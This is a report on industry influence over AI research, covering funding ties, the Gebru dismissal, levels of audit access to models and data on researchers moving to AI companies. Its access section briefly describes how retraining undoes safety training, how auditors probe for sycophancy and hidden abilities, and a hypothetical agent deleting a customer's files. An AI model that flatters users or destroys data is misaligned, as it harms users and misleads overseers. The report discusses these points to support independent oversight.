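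Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding of another 16 ethics researchers, so the share with direct funding could be from 39 to 71 percent. The share among professors who worked on AI in general was also 58 percent, so the count is not evidence that companies singled out ethicists. The four universities are among the richest in the field and may not be typical. The paper's comparison with tobacco companies is even weaker evidence of intent, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge. Litigation forced tobacco companies to release documents about their motives, and no such archive exists for technology companies.

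Later counts cover more papers. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2024 and found that 28 percent had at least one author affiliated with a company, as did more than a third of those from 2024. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences. The share of papers with such funding rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, and was 9 percent in 2022. The two counts differ partly because a company can employ an author without being acknowledged as a funder.

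Research on social media comes closer to showing an effect. Bak-Coleman and West's team examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, collaboration or employment, but only 20 percent of the articles mentioned any tie. The true share is probably higher than 49 percent, because when the team checked journal editors' CVs, public records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

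Industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, but unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. One would expect roughly this pattern if companies preferred studies that put the responsibility on users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not establish whether companies had changed researchers' interests or had funded people whose interests already suited them.

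*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose honest methods tend to give results it likes, then leaves them alone. Those scientists publish more, win promotion and train others in the same methods. This can tilt research in the company's favour without anyone cheating, though the public may be affected in much the same way as if someone had.

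Statistical choices can have a similar effect. Meta researchers who measured benefits to users' wellbeing counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10 percent of the time. Researchers who worked with Meta on the 2020 US election applied a stricter rule. They found 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform, and chance alone would produce a result at least that strong 1.5 percent of the time. Correcting for the number of things they had tested raised that figure to 7.6 percent, which was not significant under their rule but would have been under the looser one. The correction is good practice, and different studies may have good reasons for different thresholds, but readers need to know that strictness varied with the kind of effect under study.

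This evidence supports the second premise more strongly for some kinds of AI research than for others. The medical findings are a fair reason for suspicion when a company funds a safety evaluation of its own product, because the company, like a drug company, would like a particular result. They apply less to a paper on faster training, since the company funding it usually wants the true answer.

### The dismissal of Timnit Gebru

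Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 shows what can happen when a company dislikes an employee's findings. The dispute involved a paper she had written with several colleagues about large language models, which Google already relied on heavily. The paper discussed biased training data, environmental costs and the difference between plausible text and real understanding.

*Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research* (Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), a report for a research ethics course, gives a second-hand account of the dispute between Gebru and Google. Google wanted her to retract the paper or take the company's name off it, and she asked for an open discussion instead. Gebru said Google then fired her, while Google said she had resigned after it declined to meet her conditions for staying. Google also said the paper fell short of its standards.

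According to Jurowetzki and colleagues, almost 7,000 people, including 2,695 Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her by 1 February 2021. The letter is evidence that many people shared her anger, but it doesn't establish which account is right. The paper came out later that year.

The company whose technology this paper criticised also decided whether the paper was good enough. An employer may reasonably review its employees' work, and competent reviewers might have found fault with the paper, but an employer, unlike a journal's referee, also has a say over whether the author keeps their job. One case can't show how often this happens, though Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult public relations staff on certain topics.

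### What each level of access allows

Gebru had the access that outside critics lack. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Kind of access | What the researcher gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Measuring performance and finding examples of failure |
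| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Better estimates of rare behaviour and more ways to attack the model |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), with the ability to retrain it | Systematic searches for weaknesses, hidden knowledge and suppressed abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its cause and designing tests that the developer has not run |

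Getting a dangerous answer through black-box access proves that the model can give one, but failing to get one proves much less. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, someone who tried 1,000 times would miss it about nine times out of ten. Grey-box access lets a tester use the model's own probabilities to estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear, a benefit that *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also describes.

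Casper and colleagues illustrate white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a chatbot gives conservatives and liberals different answers. By questioning the chatbot, the auditor can only collect examples of its answers. With full access, the auditor can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics. That failure is better evidence than any number of conversations in which the chatbot showed no bias.

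Retraining a model can reveal abilities that its developer has tried to remove. Several research teams have undone most of a language model's safety training by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does this learns what someone else could do with the model if its weights leaked or the developer let customers retrain it.

Researchers who can inspect every part of a model may still not fully understand it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has scaled up a thorough analysis to the largest models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a case for black-box tests, which show how a system actually behaves, work on any model and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. These tests can answer many useful questions, such as whether a chatbot gives men and women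 different salary advice, but the paper still treats them as a minimum.

After an accident, the most useful records may be outside the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as access to records of the system in use, including its instructions, logs and the actions an agent took, which differs from the definition used by Casper and colleagues. An investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a customer's files would probably ask for these records before the model's weights. A regulator who arrives after the event typically has only black-box access and needs the company's cooperation for everything else.

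In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model in which the auditors had more than black-box access and some documents. Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described outside access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion.

### The gap between internal and public models

An outsider with complete access to a public model would still miss much of what happens inside a frontier AI company. Chandar and Frazier say that companies' internal models are months ahead of their public ones. If the lead is six months and an academic takes another six to test a newly released model and publish the findings, those findings will describe a model a year older than the one the company's staff are using. Some risks also arise before release, for example if employees let a flawed model write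 code for its successor.

OpenAI's September 2026 figure for its own researchers, 3.1 days of work by agents for each day of human labour, shows how little an outsider can check. To test it, an outsider would have to know which tasks counted, who estimated how long a person would have taken, and how much of the output the researchers threw away. Agents may also do jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, so the figure does not necessarily mean that research is moving four times as fast. An outsider could not settle any of this by querying a public model and would need outside-the-box access to OpenAI's records.

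### Access on whose terms?

AI companies give some outsiders access to their systems. OpenAI, for example, has run a Red-Teaming Network, whose members try to make its models misbehave. Casper and colleagues describe such programmes as support for the company's own evaluations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that academic partnerships usually offer tightly limited access and require company approval for publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, so readers cannot check whether those assessors are independent.

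Companies can also withdraw access they have given. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies let researchers collect data on a large scale. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many academics relied on.

Security is a legitimate reason for caution, because a thief could misuse a stolen model. To reduce the risk, Casper and colleagues suggest that a company could let auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the weights, or give them a mock model for developing tests, which the company would then run on the real one. They also suggest admitting inspectors to a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under legal rules on secrecy and independence.

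These precedents show that an auditor can promise to keep a company's secrets without giving the company a veto over the conclusions. METR's agreement with OpenAI combined the two. A third party could settle disputes about whether a particular sentence reveals a secret.

Researchers who test public models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued, because trying to get harmful output may break the company's terms of use. A legal safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith, for instance by reporting a flaw privately first and leaving other users' data alone. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies could also face legal claims if they share records of how people use their AI products, and that liability safe harbours are probably necessary before researchers can get regular access. Protection for testers would reduce a company's control over research on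 its public models, but it would not give researchers access to its internal ones.

### Informed insiders and uninformed critics

Company researchers also publish findings that embarrass their employers. Anthropic has reported that people used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. An outsider could hardly have discovered this, since only Anthropic could see the conversations. Company research is influential too. Strauss and colleagues compared five AI companies with six American universities and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. A critic who can use only the public chatbot may be completely independent but still wrong. Abdalla and Abdalla, who are deeply suspicious of industry, concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless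 companies grant access to their systems.

This is a good argument for listening to company researchers but a weaker one for relying on them alone, because readers can't know how many unwelcome findings a company has withheld. In the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists made accurate forecasts of global warming, which the company did not disclose. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies report mostly on malicious users and say little about harm from ordinary, profitable use.

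Freedom from a company's control does not ensure that researchers will ask the questions the company would rather avoid. In the same comparison, 6 percent of the academic papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses, only slightly more than the 4 percent of company papers that did. Academics may lack the data for such work, or may find other topics more rewarding.

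Independence from AI companies matters more for the people who judge whether the evidence is good enough than for those who gather it. A regulator could reasonably accept the figure of 3.1 days from OpenAI's staff if someone whose career OpenAI does not control can demand the underlying records and publish the findings.

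## How many AI researchers have moved from universities to companies

Demanding a company's records and making sense of them requires expertise and independence. According to the third and fourth premises, most people with these qualities train and work in universities, which are losing them to AI companies.

Because a brain drain is a net movement, people who return, or who move from a company to a university, reduce the total. It must also be large enough to weaken universities, and a department that loses two professors and hires two equally good ones is no worse off. People who write about the subject tend to rely on one of four measures:

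- The share of AI researchers who work in industry. It shows where they are now, but not how they got there.
- The yearly rate of moves, which is the percentage of university researchers who leave for other employers in a year. It usually ignores anyone going in the other direction.
- The first jobs of new doctorates. A graduate who joins a company has not given up a professorship, though the university may have lost a future professor.
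- The loss of the most cited researchers. This can be serious even when few people leave, and the other measures do not reveal it.

Industry's share of AI researchers is the easiest measure to misread, because it can rise even while universities gain researchers. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers in universities and 1,000 in companies. Over ten years, its universities award 3,000 doctorates in AI. Of the graduates, 700 take university posts and 2,300 join companies, and 100 professors also leave for companies. If nobody retires, the universities end up with 1,600 researchers and the companies with 3,400. Industry's share has risen from 50 to 68 percent, but the universities have 60 percent more researchers. Only 100 of the companies' 2,400 new researchers had been professors. But if those 100 had supervised half of the country's doctoral students, their departure could still seriously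 harm the universities.

### Following researchers through payroll records

Most earlier studies tracked researchers through the affiliations on their papers, so people who joined companies and then published less dropped out of the data. The economists Ufuk Akcigit, Craig Chikis, Emin Dinlersoz and Nathan Goldschlag avoided this problem in *Attention and Money Is All You Need* (March 2026) by linking papers to American payroll records.

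They started with Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications that lists authors' names and institutions. For each author, they searched government records for people of that name within 50 miles of the institution, which often produced several candidates. To identify the right one, they found the institution in the US Census Bureau's register of employers and looked for a candidate who had been on its payroll within two years of the paper's publication. They could then follow that person's earnings and employers from 2001 to 2021, even if the person never published again.

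Akcigit and colleagues counted people as AI researchers if the field they had published in most was one of seven, including machine learning, computer vision and data science. They identified 42,000 people this way. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

The number of AI researchers in universities also rose, as in the invented example. The table's percentages are calculated from the study's head counts, which group several years together, so the final share is slightly below the annual figure of 68 percent.

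| | Early 2000s | Around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in universities | 3,800 | 12,000 |
| AI researchers in industry | 3,500 | 22,500 |
| Industry share, AI researchers | 48% | 65% |
| Industry share, scientists in all fields | 43% | 58% |

The number of AI researchers at universities about tripled over the period. Industry's share rose by 17 percentage points in AI and by 14 in science as a whole, so most of the shift in AI may have little to do with AI itself.

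Some of the rise in industry's share may occur because the study counts anyone who has published a paper as a researcher from then on. A person who wrote two papers as a doctoral student in 2003 and has managed a software team ever since would still count as an industry AI researcher in 2019. As these graduates accumulate, industry's share can rise even if companies do no more research.

"Industry" also covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks. A professor who left to test models at a non-profit such as METR would count as having gone to industry, although the move might help oversight. So would someone who founded a company, as Douglas Hanley did when he left a tenured post at the University of Pittsburgh. A professor with two jobs is counted in whichever sector pays more, so someone who still teaches but earns most of their income at Google counts as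 an industry researcher. The 68 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many people universities have lost to frontier AI companies.

Errors in linking are less of a concern. Akcigit and colleagues matched 63 percent of paper-author pairs, and at least one author on 81 percent of papers. They tended to miss people who lived far from the institution listed on their papers, and incomplete names caused further errors. Since the match rates were stable over the period, unmatched authors probably don't explain the trend.

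The dates and the choice of fields limit the study more. The data end in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and do not directly measure the hiring that worried Chandar and Frazier. They also leave out most of the economists, lawyers and philosophers whose departures became news in 2026, because those people publish mainly in other fields.

### Who leaves, and for which employers

In 2021, about 3.4 percent of university AI researchers moved to an employer outside higher education, compared with 2.2 percent around 2010. At the 2021 rate, about 400 of the 12,000 researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues could match would leave each year. About 70 percent of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years, so some of the departures were temporary.

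Most of the researchers who moved were under 40. The yearly rate for this group rose from 3.1 percent at the start of the period to 6.6 percent at the end. The rate for those aged 40 or over also nearly doubled, from 0.6 to 1.1 percent, but about one person in 90 moving each year is hard to describe as an exodus of established professors.

The rate for younger people also includes some doctoral students who graduate and join companies, which is not a drain in the usual sense. Many doctoral students are on a university's payroll as research or teaching assistants, so the data can record them as academics who left for industry. A growing field with more doctoral students will therefore tend to have a higher departure rate, even if no professor leaves.

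Young researchers who left universities went most often to professional and technical services, which include much of the computer industry, or to the information sector. Those over 45 were more likely to go into health care. Akcigit and colleagues defined an incumbent as a firm more than 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees. After 2017, the yearly rate at which young researchers moved to incumbents rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the rate for other employers stayed at 2.6 percent.

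The study links this rise to the publication of the transformer design in 2017, which rewarded companies with a lot of data and computing power. This is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence of cause, and departures among young researchers had been rising since the 2008–2009 recession. The study's definition of an incumbent may also have contributed to the rise. Google was founded in 1998, so if the study measured firms' ages from their founding, Google became an incumbent shortly after 2017. Its hires would then have started to count as hires by an incumbent, even if its hiring had not changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would all have been too young to count as incumbents.

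Some researchers work for a company without leaving the university. The share of university AI researchers with a second job outside higher education rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021. These figures are probably too low, because the payroll data exclude consulting fees and other contract income. These professors continue to teach, but those who study the company that employs them no longer meet the pay condition of independence.

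### The pay gap

Pay in the two sectors has moved far apart among the highest-paid researchers. The study's "top 1 percent" figure is roughly the pay at the 99th percentile. All amounts in the table are in 2015 dollars.

| Pay at the 99th percentile | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | About $1.5 million |

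The best-paid AI researchers in industry earned about twice as much as the best-paid AI academics in 2001 and about five times as much in 2021. This gap grew by about 400 percent in AI, compared with about 75 percent among scientists in all fields. Industry's share of researchers rose almost as much in other fields as in AI, but the rise in top pay was largely confined to AI. The actual pay gap is probably larger, because payroll records leave out share options that employees haven't exercised and later gains in the value of their shares.

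University AI researchers earned 22 percent less on average in 2021 than in 2001, after inflation. Most professors did not take a pay cut of that size, since average pay for university scientists in general hardly changed. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the fall to a growing proportion of doctoral students and adjuncts, who teach on short contracts, among the people they counted. This growth also helps explain why the number of university AI researchers tripled, since many of them must have been students or temporary staff.

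Typical AI researchers who left for industry gained much less than the top earners did. Three years after the move, they earned 63 percent more than comparable researchers who had moved between universities. For scientists in all fields, the difference was 23 percent. A university might keep some researchers who face a typical pay gap by offering better conditions or more time for research. To match industry pay at the 99th percentile, it would need another $1.5 million a year for each researcher.

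### What researchers publish after they leave

To estimate how a move to industry changes a researcher's output, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who made that move with researchers who changed universities. Both groups were willing to change jobs, so they are more alike than people who left and people who stayed would be. The comparison also accounted for age, field and year. It included only leavers who had spent at least four years in universities and then stayed out of them for the year of the move and the next three, so it covers only lasting departures.

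Three years after the move, the researchers who left were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the comparison group's. They had averaged 2.1 papers a year before the move, which implies about 0.7 afterwards. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, from 65 percent.

Researchers who left universities produced 530 percent more patents, but from a low base. Their average rate rose from 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years, to roughly one every two and a half years. Patents disclose inventions, but companies write them to protect products, and they are a poor substitute for papers that test whether a model is safe.

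Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer science researchers between 2005 and 2020 to learn whether publishing a paper at an AI conference causes a move to a top technology firm or is only correlated with it. Talented people publish more and also get more job offers, so simply comparing researchers who published with those who didn't can't show whether publishing caused the move.

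One study compared authors whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers were rejected. If the two groups really were similar, luck with referees would explain much of the difference in which papers were accepted. This brings the study close to a natural experiment, which uses an event outside the researchers' control to separate cause from association. Getting a paper accepted raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the following one to three years.

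Universities promote people for publishing at the same conferences where firms look for recruits. When a department produces better AI papers, its staff will therefore tend to get more offers from firms. Men were more likely to go to top firms, while publication made female students and postdocs more likely to get a tenure-track job. This fits the payroll data, in which women's share of AI researchers rose from 16 to 29 percent in universities but only from 19 to 23 percent in industry.

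Miserocchi and colleagues also found that people published less after they moved to top firms. They estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year as a result. Some of those papers might not have been valuable, and the estimate would overstate the net loss if universities hired replacements who published as much. The work may also continue inside the company, where colleagues can read it, but outside overseers can't use findings that stay there.

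### The most cited researchers

Departures would do more damage if universities lost their most influential researchers first. A 2021 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues found a net flow of researchers to companies, particularly from elite universities. Deep learning specialists and highly cited researchers were more likely than others to move. Those who moved received more citations at first, but this advantage later faded.

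Roman Jurowetzki and Daniel Hain studied the subject again with two new co-authors in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025). Using OpenAlex, an open database of publications, they again found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave, particularly for major technology firms. Scholars who left tended to publish less novel papers with less impact than before.

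One explanation is that companies direct researchers towards products and away from open-ended questions. Another is that they keep their most original work secret and publish only the less interesting papers. The decline could also be partly a statistical effect, because companies tend to hire people after an unusually successful period, and most people would then do somewhat less well wherever they worked. Only the first two explanations would concern a regulator, since either would mean that the public learns less from these researchers than it used to.

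In the payroll data, people who left for industry had published an average of 2.1 papers a year before they moved, compared with 3.4 for people who moved between universities, so the average leaver wasn't especially productive. This can be consistent with the earlier finding. The payroll study includes everyone who left for any employer outside higher education, so a few leading researchers could be leaving for Google while a much larger group of less prominent researchers takes other jobs. A young researcher may also have written only a few papers that many people cite.

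The figure that writers on the brain drain often repeat, that young, highly cited academics are "100 times more likely" to move to industry, compares two groups and does not measure how many people have left. It means little without the comparison group, and the payroll data rule out the most natural ones. If 3.4 percent of university AI researchers leave each year, 100 times that rate would be 340 percent. Even 100 times the rate for academics aged 40 or over would be 110 percent. People under 40 leave about six times as often as those older colleagues. A ratio of 100 is possible only if almost nobody in the comparison group leaves, which might be true of older academics with ordinary citation counts. A study that counted only moves to the largest technology firms would find lower rates and could more easily produce such a ratio.

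### Where new doctorates take their first jobs

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives more recent figures on the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. In 2022, 280 went into industry and 79 into academia. In 2024, 288 went into industry, 145 into academia and nine into government. The 2024 academic figure is the highest since the series began in 2010. Industry's share fell from 77 to 65 percent over the two years, and Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a brain drain.

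The increase is encouraging for universities, but the conclusion goes too far. Data on first jobs would not show whether senior professors were leaving at the same time. An academic first job may also be a two- or three-year postdoctoral post, after which the person can still join a company. The flat industry figure may mean that graduates had come to prefer universities or that companies had stopped increasing their hiring.

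Newer data suggest that the change may not last. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers computing departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. Its figures on jobs include all computing doctorates, not AI alone. Among the 63 departments and schools that reported consistently, industry's share of graduates from American universities whose first job was known changed as follows:

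| Year | Industry's share of first jobs |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 60.4% |
| 2022 | 63.1% |
| 2023 | 60.0% |
| 2024 | 54.8% |
| 2025 | 61.4% |

Academia's share fell from 40.1 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025. The AI Index's figures end in 2024, which would have been a high point for academia if AI graduates followed the same pattern.

Even these figures are uncertain. Across all the departments that responded in 2025, 935 of the 1,515 graduates with known jobs, or 62 percent, went to industry. The Computing Research Association has no information on another 578. If all of them had joined companies, industry's share would be 72 percent, and if none had, it would be 45 percent. The yearly changes are small compared with that range, so one good or bad year for universities is weak evidence of a trend.

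New doctoral graduates in other fields have also been turning away from universities. *Faculty recruitment panic in higher ed is real* (Johnson, 2026), an article for the education consultancy EAB, cites national figures on new graduates with definite jobs in the United States, excluding postdoctoral posts. The share who took academic jobs fell from 56 percent in 2004 to 49 percent in 2014 and 40 percent in 2024. Low pay, few tenure-track openings and long training had been putting people off for years. AI companies can't be responsible for most of this decline, though their offers presumably make the problem worse in computing.

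### Does growth in university posts make up for the losses?

Companies hire many academics, but a sceptic could still deny that there is a brain drain, arguing that universities train and hire more people than they lose. The payroll data support this view up to 2021, when universities had three times as many AI researchers as two decades earlier. Industry's share of AI papers had risen only from 27 to 32 percent by the end of that period, so universities still wrote about two-thirds of them. Departures across higher education have not surged either. Johnson reports that 6.3 percent of tenure-track faculty in all fields left their jobs in 2024. She calls the problem a slow erosion of academic careers rather than an exodus, though her main concern is the political climate.

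The sceptic's case is strongest for oversight, which needs far fewer experts than the companies employ. Even if only one in a hundred of the 12,000 were both suitable and independent, that would be 120 people, a respectable number for a national evaluation programme. They would be just as able to do the work if industry's share rose to 80 percent.

But the sceptic has to show that the new people can replace those who left. The fall in average pay suggests that much of the growth consists of doctoral students and temporary staff. A department that loses five professors and gains 15 students has grown by ten people, but it is probably worse at training the next group because it has fewer supervisors.

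The latest faculty counts are also less favourable than the forecasts. Stanford HAI cites projections that tenure-track faculty in computing and information departments would rise from 4,220 in 2024–25 to 4,721 in 2026–27. In the departments that the Computing Research Association followed over time, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 percent in 2025, associate professors by 1.1 percent and full professors by 5.4 percent. Departments expect to have about 11.5 percent more assistant professors the following year, but they may fall short if their budgets shrink or their preferred candidates join companies.

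This decline covers all of computing and combines retirements, vacant posts and resignations, so it doesn't prove that researchers are leaving for AI companies. There should be plenty of applicants for academic jobs in the short term, because the consistently reporting departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 51 percent more than in 2020. However, most of these graduates started before the recent fall in admissions. New doctoral enrolments dropped by 15 percent in 2025, and the Computing Research Association expects that the number of doctorates may be at or near its peak.

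The fourth premise is therefore better supported for young researchers, and for some of the most cited ones, than for university AI researchers in general. Most of these counts don't separate senior from junior researchers, so a university that lost its best-known AI professor and hired three postdocs would appear to have gained two researchers. Settling the dispute for senior staff would require extending the payroll study past 2021 and separating tenured AI professors from students and temporary staff.

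## The professors who joined AI companies in 2026

The payroll records stop in 2021, so most of what outsiders know about senior academics at AI companies in 2026 comes from journalists' lists of names. The Atlantic published the largest list in July 2026, identifying more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Writing for an Italian technology site, De Agostini (2026) repeats the figure in *Intelligenza artificiale* and adds that observers think it is too low.

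The 80 professors did not necessarily all leave universities in 2026. The former professors among them may have left years earlier, and some of the current ones are on leave. The payroll study *Attention and Money Is All You Need* implies that about 400 university AI researchers a year were already moving to other employers in 2021, though that figure includes students and moves to every kind of employer.

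The Information, a technology news site, compiled a shorter list of academics who had joined leading AI companies since January. Four of the people on it are Sanmi Koyejo, Bo Li, Maissam Barkeshli and Rahul Jain, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* ("Top American professors are leaving in batches for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants").

Lists like these favour moves that make the news. Companies announce when they hire a well-known professor, but people rarely announce that they have turned down an offer. In 2025 an academic at New York University told Fortune that he had received "many" offers from industry and that his university commitments came first. Nobody counts people like him, and the lists don't show whom the universities hired as replacements. We therefore can't use them to calculate the rate of departure or the net loss, but they show which fields the companies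 recruit from and, in some cases, on what terms.

### Leave or resignation

In a personal report on the moves, *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？* ("Why have they all gone to AI labs?"), ktwu01 points out that joining an AI company can mean resigning, taking leave, working part-time or visiting. The table gives the terms for 11 academics whose moves journalists or colleagues reported in 2026.

| Academic | Field | University | Company | Terms |
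|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelani Nelson | Computer science | Berkeley | Anthropic | Leave, on one second-hand account |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Computer science | Stanford | Meta | Unclear |
| Bo Li | Computer science | Illinois | Meta | Not reported |
| Rahul Jain | Computer science | Southern California | Google DeepMind | Leave |
| Chad Jones | Economics | Stanford | Anthropic | Leave |
| Anton Korinek | Economics | Virginia | Anthropic | Leave |
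| Alex Imas | Economics | Chicago | Google DeepMind | Leave |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Mathematics | Toronto | OpenAI | Leave |
| Maissam Barkeshli | Physics | Maryland | Anthropic | Not reported |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy | Illinois | Anthropic | Leave, then resignation |
| Henry Shevlin | Philosophy | Cambridge | Google DeepMind | Not reported |

Six of the 11 professors are on leave, and Levinstein is the only one known to have resigned. The evidence for Nelson's leave is the weakest of the six. It comes from ktwu01, who writes that Berkeley announced he was stepping down as department chair to take leave in industry. Koyejo may keep teaching or take full leave, according to 张.

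Reports also disagree about where Barkeshli worked. 张 places him at the University of Virginia, while De Agostini mentions an unnamed theoretical physicist from the University of Maryland who joined Anthropic. That physicist is almost certainly Barkeshli, and Maryland is more likely to be correct. 张 may have confused him with Korinek, who did go from Virginia to Anthropic.

### Computer scientists

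The Atlantic reported that Meta hired at least three computer science professors within a few weeks. Koyejo and Li are probably two of them. A third may be Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, since the Chinese financial site that published 张's article reported in late June that Song was joining Meta.

Koyejo, Li and Song had worked together on the kind of testing that oversight needs. In 2023 all three helped write *DecodingTrust*, which examined whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced toxic or biased text, leaked private information or gave way to hostile prompts. They could do similar work at Meta, perhaps better, with more computing power. But they could no longer study Meta independently, and if they found fault with OpenAI, readers would have the same doubts that Google raised about critics funded by Oracle.

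Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, told The Information that the West will find it harder to compete with Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download, if its best researchers keep joining companies that build closed ones. Two of the moves fit her description. Jain worked on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for small open models before he went to Google DeepMind, and one of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model.

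Open models also matter to oversight, because they are the only large models that most academics can inspect and retrain without a company's permission. A researcher in California can inspect a Chinese open model as thoroughly as an American one, so universities could fall behind China in building open models and still have plenty to study. Oversight would suffer more if universities lost the people who know how to study these models.

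When Nelson left, Berkeley lost a head of department as well as a researcher. Joey Gonzalez, another Berkeley computer scientist, says that faculty departures rose sharply in 2026 and that the knock-on effects are far more serious than most people realise. He is well placed to observe Berkeley, but the university is close to most of the companies and its staff are unusually sought after, so his impression may not hold for computer science departments elsewhere.

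### Economists

Universities have far fewer AI specialists in economics than in computer science. Economists have been slow to study AI, according to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine drawing on The Economist. Two months into covid, nearly a third of new papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates much of the latest American economics research, dealt with the pandemic's effects. In 2024 the bureau still released more papers on covid than on AI.

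The field is so small that losing three people can matter. Korinek is the world's second most cited economist on AI, according to the database IDEAS/RePEc. Imas kept a tracker of the evidence on AI and productivity, which showed encouraging gains in small studies but little sign of large effects on the whole economy. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organisation focused on AI and work, told Tiku that "there isn't an endless bench of experts" who know the technology well and have the public's trust. She expects the recruits to press their employers to release more data, but thinks the public will lose something if the recruits can't speak freely.

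The economists who left may also expect more from AI than those who stayed. Jones, Korinek and Imas had all published research on the benefits that highly advanced AI could bring. Most academic economists expect less. Exame reports a survey by Basil Halperin and colleagues that asked people to imagine AI matching or surpassing the brightest humans by 2030. In that scenario, the median academic economist expected the American economy to grow by about 4 percent in 2050, compared with 5.3 percent among AI researchers.

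If companies mainly recruit optimists, the optimists in the debate could end up with access to company data that the sceptics lack. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who ranks first in the list where Korinek is second, told MIT Technology Review that he hoped the companies did not want economists only to promote their views or add to the hype. Three appointments are too few to show that companies are mainly choosing optimists, and Imas's tracker had not been very favourable to the industry.

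Access to data is one of the main attractions of these jobs, but the data may be less useful for studying employment than outsiders assume. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026, had pushed OpenAI to publish figures on how people use ChatGPT. When policymakers asked her about the figures at a summit in India, she had to explain that workers' conversations with a chatbot are only partial evidence and can't show that an outsourced worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. She told Tiku that a researcher would have to watch a company redesign its whole way of working to see that coming.

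A university economist could study such a company from outside, with its cooperation or with payroll records. Moving to Anthropic or Google therefore helps less with this question than with examining a model's internals.

Some of the companies' economic research has been thin. In March Anthropic published a finding that people get better at using Claude with experience, which The Economist considered obvious. Policymakers and reporters still read this research. In July a Google report on AI use concluded that the technology was helping workers rather than replacing them, and major news outlets repeated this in their headlines. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, who is on leave from Duke University, argues that his team helps by publishing quickly, while governments still have time to decide what to do.

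In July the Federal Reserve also named Jones to a task force on AI, where, according to Anthropic, he serves as an independent expert. Under this report's definition, he is not independent of Anthropic while it pays him, though he may well give candid advice. The Federal Reserve can use his knowledge of AI and growth, but it should ask someone else to assess Anthropic's claims about jobs.

### A mathematician, a physicist and several philosophers

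In July, Jacob Tsimerman, 38, won the most prestigious award in mathematics and minutes later told a press conference that he would soon start work in OpenAI's safety division. OpenAI has hired other mathematicians and physicists, including specialists in black holes and string theory.

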